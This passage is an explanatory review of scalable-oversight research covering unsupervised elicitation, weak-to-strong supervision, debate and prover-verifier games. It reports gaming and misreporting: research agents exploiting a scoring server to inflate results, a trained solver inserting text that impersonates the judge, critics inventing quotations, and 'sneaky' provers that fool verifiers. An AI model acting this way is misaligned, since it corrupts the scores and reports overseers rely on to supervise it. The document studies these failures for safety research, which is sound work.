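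The loss has two parts. The first is low when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should because exactly one of the answers is true. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5 to both, so the second part is low only when one of the probabilities is close to zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a total loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. In another test, the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. The accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS's accuracy did not fall, so the model apparently still represented right answers that it no longer gave.

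However, swapping true and false leaves the loss unchanged. Burns and colleagues scored the probe both ways and reported the better result, which requires labels, though they also described a way to choose without them. The probe can also learn a property other than truth if only one of two opposite answers has it. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed that when a prompt describes a character's opinion, CCS can learn which answer the character agrees with instead of which one is true.

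### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, proposed a method that depends more on the meaning of the task. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) searches for a set of labels that the model finds easy to predict from one another and that don't contradict each other. For a set D of examples x with labels y, the first quantity is mutual predictability,

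P(D) = Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other examples and their labels)

where p is the probability that the pretrained model gives to a label after reading the others in its prompt. The second, I(D), counts the pairs of labels that contradict each other. The score is

U(D) = αP(D) − I(D)

where α sets how much predictability counts relative to consistency.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements.

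1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking the tests.

The probabilities in this table are invented to show how the score works.

| Labels for statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label, given the other three | P(D) | Contradictions | U(D), α = 1 | U(D), α = 50 |
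| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False, True, False, True | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 | −21.1 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 2 | −2.21 | −12.3 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −2.04 | −102.2 |

Giving every statement the same label makes the labels very easy to predict, because after three "True" labels a model assigns a high probability to another "True". But statements 1 and 2 cannot both be true, nor can 3 and 4. With α at 1, these two contradictions are enough to rank the uniform labels last.

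Wen and colleagues usually set α to 50, which would give the uniform labels the best score in this example. The penalty alone is therefore too weak, but the search also repairs contradictions directly. When the researchers removed the consistency rules on a task that compares pairs of replies, the search almost always gave everything the same label.

The labels in the last row are those in the first with true and false swapped, and they are just as consistent. They score lower only because the model has learned roughly what "harmless" means and assigns a low probability to calling lying harmless. The CCS loss includes no comparable information about what the labels mean.

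Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually.

1. The program gives random labels to a few examples, usually eight, and repairs any contradictions.
2. It picks another example, preferably one with a logical connection to those it has already labelled. It can also return to a labelled example, which lets it correct earlier mistakes.
3. It gives this example the label that the model considers most likely in light of the others.
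4. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the consistent combinations for that pair and keeps the one with the highest score.
5. It accepts the change if U(D) has risen. If U(D) has fallen by an amount d, it accepts with probability e^(−d/T), where T starts at 10 and gradually shrinks.

The last step lets the search escape from a poor start. At T = 10, the search accepts a 5-point drop 61% of the time, compared with less than 1% of the time at T = 1. Once the labels are complete, the researchers fine-tune the model on them or put them in its prompt as examples.

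### Results without labels

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on Meta's Llama 3.1 models. The tasks were to check solutions to school mathematics problems, spot false answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, choose the more helpful and harmless of two replies, and tell which of two blog posts a man wrote.

| Task | Pretrained model, prompt only | CCS | ICM | Training on given labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
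| School mathematics | 48% | 67% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Common misconceptions | 60% | 63% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Helpful and harmless replies | 50% | 53% | 68.0% | 65.5% |
| Author's gender | about 65% | – | 79.7% | 80.5% |

For the replies, one crowd worker labeled each pair, while the test used the majority verdict of four people. ICM predicted that verdict better than a model trained on individual workers' choices. For the other tasks, the given labels were the correct answers, and ICM came within about a point of them.

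Guessing a blogger's gender from their posts is the clearest case of a model being better at a task than its supervisors. Five people were right 60% of the time, and using their labels as examples failed to bring out the model's full ability. ICM, which used none of their labels, reached 80%. The researchers could measure accuracy only because the bloggers had stated their gender.

The team then used a version of ICM suited to longer texts to train an assistant. The pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet labelled which answer in each of 5,000 pairs was more helpful, harmless and honest, and the team trained a reward model on these labels. They trained a second reward model on human labels of the same quality as those Anthropic uses for its products. They then ran 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning with each reward model.

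The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety, and worse on mathematics and coding, where the researchers suspect the human labels were especially good. The scores came from a reward model built for Claude 4 Opus, not from people, so they measure how closely each assistant met Anthropic's existing standard.

Human labels had a clearer advantage when the reward models were tested directly. With 5,000 pairs each, the Claude 4 Sonnet reward model trained on human labels was more accurate on average than the one trained with ICM. On two difficult sets of comparisons, most of the reward models tested did little better than guessing, while the one trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66% accuracy.

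### How much of this is due to ICM?

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, found that much simpler methods work nearly as well on the same tasks. Adding a few randomly labeled examples to the prompt closed 53% to 93% of the performance gap between a bare prompt and one full of correctly labeled examples. The examples show the model what the task is and what form an answer takes, though random labels can't teach it which answers are right.

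The researchers then used the model's predictions as examples for the next round of predictions and removed contradictions after each round. This closed 83% to 100% of the gap. The method doesn't directly maximise mutual predictability, though reusing predictions may still raise it.

They also had trouble reproducing ICM with the published code and settings. On the pairs of replies, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before it had labelled all 256 examples. Someone using ICM because no correct labels existed could not have measured this accuracy, so they would not have known when to stop.

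Two of the benchmark results also look less impressive. For the common misconceptions, the consistency rules were based on the correct labels, because two answers to a question had to share a label if both were right or both were wrong. One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host the national government, and the data give London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg the same label. If a model labels London correctly with high confidence, it can therefore get the other three right from the rule alone. For the blog posts, the new team's bare prompt scored about 75% instead of 65%, perhaps because its format differed, so there was less hidden ability to bring out.

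The match with human labels depended on small training sets. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the number of examples from about 2,000 to about 30,000, training on correct labels improved accuracy by around 10 points. The simple unsupervised methods gained less, and in most cases they failed to improve or collapsed. The researchers did not test ICM at this scale. Their explanation is that a larger set of correct labels teaches the model something new, while elicitation can only use what the model already knows.

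### The poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues built one task that they expected ICM to fail, based on a hypothetical user who likes any poem that mentions the sun. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun", and the researchers counted that one as better. They told a Llama model only to judge which poem was better. After ICM, its accuracy was no better than chance.

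A model could easily follow the rule if someone stated it, and labels based on it would probably predict one another well. But nothing the model has learned about good poems would lead it to that rule. Wen and colleagues say that a concept must be salient to the model, meaning that the model readily draws on it when given the task.

The preferences of well-known groups are easier to recover, because people have written about them. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) had a Llama model label survey questions as people in a particular country would answer them. With these labels as examples, a chat version of the model predicted the country's most common answer to other questions 71.7% of the time, compared with 71.2% when the examples were real survey answers.

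For some countries, the model needed a few real answers. Its accuracy for Nigeria started at roughly chance level. The researchers supplied four real answers, chosen from the questions where the model's labels were least certain, and accuracy rose by more than 30 points to 70%. With four answers to randomly chosen questions, it reached only 42%. These experiments used one fixed random seed, so the size of the gain is uncertain. But a large effect from so few answers is plausible, because the labels are chosen to fit together and correcting one can change many others.

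Mahbub and colleagues also compared ICM's labels with equally accurate labels whose errors did not fit together. On two opinion surveys, predictions were about eight points more accurate with ICM's coherent labels. Wen and colleagues had found a similar advantage on their tasks. Coherent labels give a model a clear concept to follow, which helps when the concept is nearly right but would make the model follow a wrong concept more closely.

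### Coherence as a short description

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a mathematical account of why this kind of search can work at all. They define the coherence of a set of answers a₁ to a_N as

coherence = Σ log₂ p(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

where p is again the pretrained model's probability. With the sign reversed, this is the number of bits needed to write down the whole set using a code based on the model's predictions. Maximising coherence therefore means preferring the answers with the shortest joint description. ICM predicts each label from all the others instead of only the earlier ones, so it maximises a close relative of this quantity.

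In their example, a model gives a 30% chance that someone puts mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and a 17.5% chance that someone puts mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries. Three other combinations without mayonnaise also have a 17.5% chance each. Considered separately, mustard is more popular than mayonnaise on burgers (35% against 30%), and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise on fries. But mayonnaise on both takes 1.74 bits to describe, while mustard with ketchup takes 2.51, so mayonnaise on both is the most coherent pair. In the same way, a search for coherence can reject an answer that the model rates as likely by itself but that fits badly with the rest, which sharpening each answer separately cannot do.

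This helps identify true answers only if they fit together better than false ones under the model's predictions. The researchers prove a worst-case guarantee on accuracy, which is strongest when the model's predictions are closest to the process that generated the correct answers. They argue that a pretrained model is the best available choice. They also note that a better worst-case guarantee need not mean better results in practice, and they have not compared coherence with rival methods.

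According to the theory, the supervision comes from pretraining. The search itself uses no labels, but it relies on the probabilities of a model that has already learned from an enormous amount of text containing correct answers. Qiu and colleagues call the full pipeline semi-supervised because it combines examples that have answers with examples that don't.

They use the same point to answer the objection that a conspiracy theory can be perfectly coherent. Most such theories clash with what the model learned in pretraining, so they take many bits to describe. This reply works only where the model has learned more truth than falsehood about the subject. The researchers accept that the search may otherwise settle on a coherent but false set of answers.

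Their own experiments show both possibilities. In the first, a very small model assigned higher probability to GPT-5's deliberately wrong solutions to mathematics problems than to its honest ones. When the researchers instead measured how much related solutions helped to predict one another, the honest ones scored higher. In the second, Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly rewrote its answers to 12 scientific and 4 emotional questions to fit together better. The answers came to share an emotional tone, even on the scientific questions, and one described photosynthesis as "A sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The researchers had chosen a set-up in which this effect was especially clear.

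### Harder tests

In February 2026, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues argued in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual benchmarks had made these methods look better than they are. In those benchmarks, truth is the most salient difference between examples, right and wrong answers are about equally common, and every question has an answer. The team built datasets that each lack one of these properties.

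They tested CCS, other unsupervised probes, and reusing a model's predictions as examples, which they chose as a substitute for ICM that needs less compute. They also tested easy-to-hard generalization, in which a model or probe learns from easy questions with reliable labels in the hope that what it learns also works on hard ones. The easy task was to say which of two numbers is larger.

The test for misleading features used pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, with an added line saying that a professor agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2, presumably because a professor's opinion affects the model more than grammar does.

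More worryingly, when the researchers asked in the prompt whether political statements were factually correct, the labels from nearly every method matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts. When they asked which online comments were sexually explicit, the labels from most methods matched toxicity at least as closely as explicitness. In both cases, the methods tended to pick up a more salient concept than the one named in the prompt.

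The test of unbalanced data used sequences of computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran dummy malware. A method's score was the probability that it ranked a safe sequence above a malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. When 99% or all of the training examples were safe, as a developer should expect when looking for rare sabotage, no method that learned from them scored above 0.75. Easy-to-hard training, which did not use these examples, scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

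CCS has a weakness when every claim in the training set is correct. Every "yes" version is then true, so subtracting the average "yes" activations removes the signal for truth along with the signal for the word "yes". CCS did get worse on mathematics when all the training solutions were correct. But it did as well as usual, or better, when all of them were wrong, which the same reasoning cannot explain.

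To test the methods on unanswerable questions, the team mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions, such as views on how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give extreme scores to the mathematics and middling scores to the opinions. The researchers calculated the share of the variation in scores that came from the mathematics, which is 50% for a method that treats both kinds of question alike. Every method stayed below 60%, although some ranked the mathematics solutions well. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary of the work, reports that the method of reusing predictions came to mark all politically liberal answers as correct.

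Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. One combined many probes into an ensemble, in case some had found the right concept. The other favoured probes that worked on the easy labelled task. One family of ensembles avoided confusing facts with politics but did not solve the problem with online comments. The researchers concluded that no method performed reliably on any of the challenges.

They did not test fine-tuning, and the mixture of mathematics and politics is artificial, so ICM in its original form might do somewhat better. But they used correct labels to decide which end of each unsupervised probe meant "true", an advantage a developer without labels would not have.

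### Which concept did the method find?

Canavan and colleagues could recognise these failures because they had the correct labels. A developer who uses unsupervised elicitation because nobody can supply correct labels would see only coherent answers.

Suppose a model has learned both what is true and what experts believe, and the two agree on 950 of 1,000 questions. The developer can check answers only where the experts are right, so the 200 answers checked all come from those 950. A method that extracts expert opinion would pass this check as easily as one that extracts the truth, but it would give wrong answers to the other 50 questions, where the experts are wrong and better answers are most needed.

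Consistency can't separate the two concepts, because an expert who believes a claim also rejects its opposite. Coherence may favour the wrong one. For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stomach ulcers mainly on stress and acid, although bacteria cause most of them. That belief fitted the textbooks, treatments and advice of the time, so it would probably be highly coherent with whatever else a model learned from text of that period. Mistaken human beliefs can be both consistent and salient, which Shrivastava and colleagues give as a reason not to expect these techniques to bring out superhuman knowledge.

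Easy labelled tasks can distinguish between concepts a probe might have learned only if those concepts give different answers to easy questions. Comparing numbers can show that a probe has learned political leaning instead of truth, but it can't show that a probe has learned expert opinion, because experts are always right about which number is larger. This problem is close to Christiano's worry about a system that learns to predict what people would label as good. A better test would use questions that experts get wrong and that later evidence settles, such as the outcome of a surprising experiment. Few such questions exist for "harmless" or "helpful", since no later event settles what those words should mean.

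Eliciting the wrong concept is most dangerous when the mistake would go unnoticed. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using elicitation to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people would miss. Nobody could test the detector on real cases beforehand, so it might appear to work until it failed catastrophically. Their experiments did not include models that deliberately interfere with the search.

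Wen and colleagues suggest keeping people in the process. People would write the principles in a constitution, ICM would label which answers follow each principle, and people would then check whether the model interprets the principles as intended. People would need help with that check on the tasks where elicitation would be most useful.

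## Can a weaker judge supervise a stronger model?

Some researchers keep human judgement in training even when it is often wrong. One approach is to train a capable model on mistaken labels and hope it learns what the supervisor meant. Another is to give the supervisor help, usually from a copy of the model being supervised.

Nobody can yet test how well people can supervise a model that outperforms them at almost everything, so most experiments have a small model supervise a larger one. The researchers withhold the correct answers and use them to measure the result.

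### Learning from a weaker teacher

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, designed the standard version of this experiment at OpenAI. (Collin Burns had also led the work on Contrast-Consistent Search.)

1. They fine-tuned a small model, the teacher, on correct answers to a task.
2. The teacher labelled new examples and made some mistakes.
3. They fine-tuned a large pretrained model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
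4. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do.

The baseline for PGR is the teacher's accuracy and the ceiling is the accuracy of the copy from step 4, so a student that only matches its teacher scores 0. The experiments used base models from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest.

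| Task | PGR from the teacher's labels alone | What helped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment | Over 20% with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | A loss term for confidence |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest teachers, over 40% for some closely matched pairs | Intermediate models |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, rarely over 20% | Practice at predicting the text of the answers |

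The confidence term rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the teacher's labels. With the weakest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. For chess, the researchers used the teacher to train a slightly larger model, then used that model to train a larger one, and so on. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, later tried several methods and found possible signs of consistent improvement only from the confidence term.

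The models are now obsolete, but the poor result on ChatGPT answers still matters, because RLHF depends on predicting people's preferences.

### Why a student can outdo its teacher

Suppose a teacher labels 1,000 film reviews as positive or negative and gets 200 wrong. If the mistakes are scattered, no simple rule fits the labels better than the true one, which matches 800 of them. A student that learns this rule gets all 1,000 reviews right. But if all 200 mistakes come from taking sarcastic reviews literally, the rule "take every review literally" fits all 1,000 labels, and a student that learns it repeats every mistake.

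Real students do some of both. Burns and colleagues found that students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so the students must have copied some errors. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by 15 percentage points, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

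Larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller students did. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold for human supervisors, because a model pretrained on an enormous amount of human writing may be able to predict human mistakes much more easily than a small model's mistakes. The abilities they tested may also have been unusually easy to elicit, since the pretraining text probably contained examples of people doing similar tasks well, whereas it would contain no examples of superhuman work.

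Two theoretical papers from May 2026 examine what the student must already know. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse a simplified model that learns a single concept. Let D be the student's distance from the correct concept. They prove that, near that concept,

pull toward the correct concept ≥ μD² − φD

where μ measures how strongly correct labels would pull the student in and φ limits how far the teacher's bias can push it away. The right-hand side is positive when D is greater than φ/μ. With μ = 1 and φ = 0.2, a student at a distance of 0.6 has a pull of at least 0.24, but at 0.2 the guarantee has shrunk to zero. The student therefore improves and then levels off at a distance that depends on the teacher's bias. The inequality holds only if the student starts close enough to the concept, and pretraining has to bring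 it there.

Yao and colleagues tested this on published snapshots from throughout the pretraining of two open models, 154 from Pythia-6.9B and 317 from OLMo-7B. The teachers had about one billion parameters. Students made from roughly the first 15 Pythia snapshots failed to beat their teacher. Students from later snapshots did, and the gains then levelled off.

Awano and Suzuki's *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) assumes that pretraining has narrowed the concept down to a small space of possibilities, so the teacher's labels only have to pick out one direction in it. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of examples needed grows as s^1.5, where s is the number of dimensions in that space, regardless of how many dimensions the input has. The student also keeps its other abilities, as long as enough of the network is devoted to them. The theorem explains how poor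 labels can be enough to teach a model a concept it nearly has, but it doesn't guarantee that the student's error will be lower than the teacher's, or explain why it would be.

Another way to avoid copying a teacher's weaknesses is to copy only its improvement. Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, take a small model before and after reinforcement learning and compute, for each possible output,

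Δ(y) = log π_after(y) − log π_before(y)

If training raised the small model's probability of a step in a proof from 10% to 40%, Δ is log 4, or 1.39. The student uses Δ as its reward. On the 2024 AIME, the trained small model scored 51.3% and a 7-billion-parameter student started at 56.7%. Imitating the small model lowered the student's score to about 50%, while learning from Δ raised it to 63.1%. The small model had learned from answers that a program could check, so this method saves computation on the larger model but still needs a reliable reward.

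### Nine Claude agents take over the research

By 2026, weak-to-strong supervision had become a test of whether AI could do alignment research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model as the teacher and a 4-billion-parameter one as the student. The main task was to choose the better of two chat replies. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

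The agents shared findings on a forum and could send predictions to a server, which returned a PGR score. Each agent started with a different, deliberately vague research direction. Without those directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and made much less progress. A fixed workflow also hurt, because it made them start full training runs before testing their ideas in small experiments.

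The comparison favored the agents. They worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working eight hours a day would have put in 112. The agents could also invent new methods, while the people were tuning existing ones. Still, the agents cost $22 an hour, so a developer could afford to give them far more time than people.

One of the agents' methods, EM Posterior, reached a PGR of 0.78 by estimating when to believe the teacher.

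1. The program asks the untrained student which reply is better, using several prompts and both orders. This gives a starting probability.
2. It estimates how reliable the teacher is on different kinds of examples, from signs such as the teacher's confidence and how much the student's answer varies between prompts. It needs no correct labels for this, because it looks for the reliabilities that make the teacher's actual labels most probable.
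3. It combines the two sources by Bayes' rule and fine-tunes the student on the resulting probabilities.
4. It uses the improved student to estimate the teacher's reliability again, and repeats the process.

Suppose the untrained student gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, and the teacher prefers B. If the teacher is right 70% of the time on such examples, the chance that A is better is 0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or 63%, so the program overrules the teacher. If the teacher is right 95% of the time, the chance falls to 17%. Another method, which scored 0.93, used Contrast-Consistent Search to decide which labels to trust.

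The ideas transferred better to mathematics than to code. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the work, the best method reached 0.94 at checking mathematics solutions and 0.47 at checking code. A second method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made results worse on code. It relied on the untrained student's own predictions, which were much weaker on code.

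Wen and colleagues also tried EM Posterior on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, but the gain of half a point was within the noise. The untrained model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels, though the team had tried only the simplest way of eliciting them.

The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. For code, agents ran the programs against tests, or worked out which language model had written each solution and which models were usually correct. Some trained with many random seeds and kept the result that happened to score best. Others changed their answer to a single test example and checked whether the score rose, which revealed the correct label. The researchers had predicted none of these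 tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught, but when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones.

The server needed the correct answers to compute a score. The students trained only on the teacher's labels, but the agents used those scores to choose among methods. For work that people can't judge, a developer would have to find methods on tasks with known answers and then apply them to that work. The experiments on code and on Claude Sonnet 4 show that this step is still unreliable.

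### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed making the supervisor's job easier by having two copies of a model debate each other. The copies answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a judge then decides which one gave the most true and useful information. This is zero-sum self-play, as in chess, except that the judge decides who wins instead of the rules of the game.

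One of their examples is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express passport service takes only two weeks. The judge now only has to decide whether two weeks is soon enough, rather than compare the two destinations in every respect.

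Counting prime numbers shows how a debate can shrink a question. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She must split her total, so she says 15 are in the first half of the range and 11 in the second. Bob knows the second half has only 10, so he challenges that number. Alice splits it again, and Bob again challenges the wrong part. After about seven rounds, Alice is left claiming that 91 is prime. The judge, who could not have counted the primes, checks that 91 is 7 × 13 and declares Bob the winner. For a range of a trillion numbers, the debate would take about 40 rounds.

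If Alice had told the truth, Bob would have had nothing to challenge. Irving and colleagues stated the general claim as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, honesty is the best strategy for both sides, and self-play should lead to it. They also proved that, with perfect play, a judge limited to fairly quick calculations could settle every problem in a very large class called PSPACE. If a widely held conjecture is true, that class includes questions that such a judge could not settle by checking a single proposed answer. They presented the proof as an analogy, since neither people nor trained models play perfectly.

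### Do debates help the judge?

Early experiments with text debates had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate helped when the debaters could read a passage hidden from the judge. Without hidden text, it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of the early success therefore probably came from debaters quoting evidence that the judge could not otherwise see.

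In one set of experiments, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the safety of mirror life. Each made three statements of at most 100 words. The human judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. Other judges questioned a single model that argued for one answer, right or wrong, and their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%.

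This is encouraging but not strong evidence. The judges of debates started below chance, partly because the researchers had arranged for about half of them to hold a mistaken general belief, so they had more room to improve. The five experiments had 507 participants, about 100 in each, and a nine-point difference between the final scores of two groups of that size could easily be chance. Even after a debate, judges were wrong more than 40% of the time. Groups of judges deciding by weighted vote did better, improving from 45.8% to 65.3%.

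Models were less consistent judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% with debate, but that drop was not statistically significant.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. In this version of debate, one model proposes a solution to a coding or logic problem, and a critic says whether it agrees. The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, and the judges in those pairings accepted fewer wrong solutions. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without testing them. Further rounds of rebuttal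 brought no measurable improvement.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but both conditions are easy to test before relying on a debate. They also make sense for people, since a reader who treats a critic as an authority is relying on the critic's honesty, and debate was supposed to make that reliance unnecessary.

### Training the debaters

A judge that handles ordinary debates well may fail once training rewards the debaters for winning. An early test was encouraging. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to debate reading-comprehension questions, and their judge became more accurate.

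The best evidence so far is from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics. The judge was the smaller Flash Lite, which never saw the correct answers. In the simple version, the judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right, and the reward was the share of favourable votes. In the debate version, a copy of the model being trained wrote a critique before the judge voted. The critic's reward was one minus the solver's, and training improved both roles.

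Without a critic, the solver learned to manipulate the judge. It inserted comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy reached its peak more slowly and then stayed there.

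| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
| --- | --- |
| Weaker judge reads the solution | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Comparison with correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows, which is only two points of accuracy. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

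The result depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. Without a limit, critics wrote increasingly long critiques and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. The researchers think critics will exploit the judge unless something restrains them. When they weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words, critics invented quotations and accused solvers of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply helped in this setting, although the replies were often full of capital letters and accusations. This doesn't contradict Elasky and colleagues' finding about rebuttals, because their debaters had not been trained to win.

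Unlike the honest opponents envisioned in the 2018 proposal, these critics learned to object to nearly everything. They were prompted to confirm correct solutions but rewarded for objecting. Debate still worked because a quibble with a correct solution is easier to answer than a real objection to a wrong one. In mathematics, the judge can check whether an objection is valid. It would have much less basis for deciding a dispute over whether a business plan is wise.

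### Arguments too tangled to refute

The prime-counting example assumes that Bob knows how many primes are in each half. If he can't count them, he may be sure that Alice's total is wrong but not know which half to challenge.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano ran debates with people in all the roles and found that a dishonest debater could often produce an "obfuscated" argument, one with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Suppose an argument has 100 equally plausible steps, one of which is false. If the honest debater has to challenge one step and can only guess, the chance of picking the false one is 1%. Barnes and Christiano had no solution to this, and the judge can't just reject every long argument whose steps nobody can fault, because true conclusions sometimes need such arguments.

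One reply is to limit debate to questions where the honest side can carry out the reasoning that leads to the right answer. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debates in which the honest side needs only a manageable amount of computation, however much the dishonest side uses. Its proofs apply to these questions, but are less useful when a model reaches a correct conclusion by intuition and can't break it into steps it could defend.

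*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes debate so that the opponent never has to say which step is false. One side, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover then challenges one of those probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the example with 100 steps, the estimator could give each step a 99% chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the chance that they are all true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, so the argument fails to establish its conclusion. The prover can't easily exploit those estimates unless it knows where the error is.

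But a sound argument with 100 uncertain steps might get the same 37%. The guarantee that an honest prover can win therefore assumes that small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion much. The protocol makes it harder to win with a tangled false argument, but it doesn't ensure that every truth has an argument robust enough to pass. Only experiments can show how often real questions have such arguments.

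### Writing solutions that are easy to check

A model could also learn to write solutions in which errors are easier to spot. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained three kinds of model in turn. A small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A "helpful" prover is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover is rewarded for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. The next verifier then trains on the sneaky prover's output.

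During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People working under time pressure also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, but worse at judging the sneaky prover's. Training that makes honest work clearer to people can therefore also produce a model that is better at deceiving them, so a developer has to be sure whether it is releasing the helpful prover or the sneaky one.

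A model that must make its solutions readable to a small verifier may lose some accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) has one model solve the problem and a second, the translator, rewrite the solution in a form that is easy to check. The solver doesn't change, so it keeps its accuracy. The paper reports better readability only as a qualitative impression and leaves tests with human readers to future work.

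### What each method asks of a person

| Method | The person's task | What has to be true for it to work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak-to-strong supervision | Label whole examples, with some mistakes | The model nearly has the right concept, and the mistakes are hard to imitate |
| Debate | Decide one disputed step | The honest side can find the flaw and show it |
| Prover-verifier games | Check a written explanation | Training had correct answers, and the explanation is honest |

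Suppose a model writes a million lines of code and a company wants to know whether they are safe to run. In weak-to-strong supervision, an engineer would label many smaller programs as safe or unsafe, making some mistakes, and then rely on a model trained on those labels to judge the million lines. In a debate, the engineer would check the one function that a critic calls dangerous. After training with a prover-verifier game, the engineer would read an explanation of how the program works and look for gaps. Weak-to-strong supervision requires the least skill per example, but gives the engineer no way to notice that the final verdict is wrong. Reading a full explanation gives the best chance of noticing a problem nobody has pointed out, but takes the most time.

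A developer can combine the methods. Irving and colleagues suggested training a reward model on human verdicts, so that people would need to judge only some of the debates. The verdicts could also serve as labels in weak-to-strong supervision, and should be better than the judge's unaided guesses. But if critics have learned one trick that always works on the judge, the labels will all be wrong in the same way, and a student copies consistent mistakes most easily.

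## What does training with little human feedback do to a model's safety?

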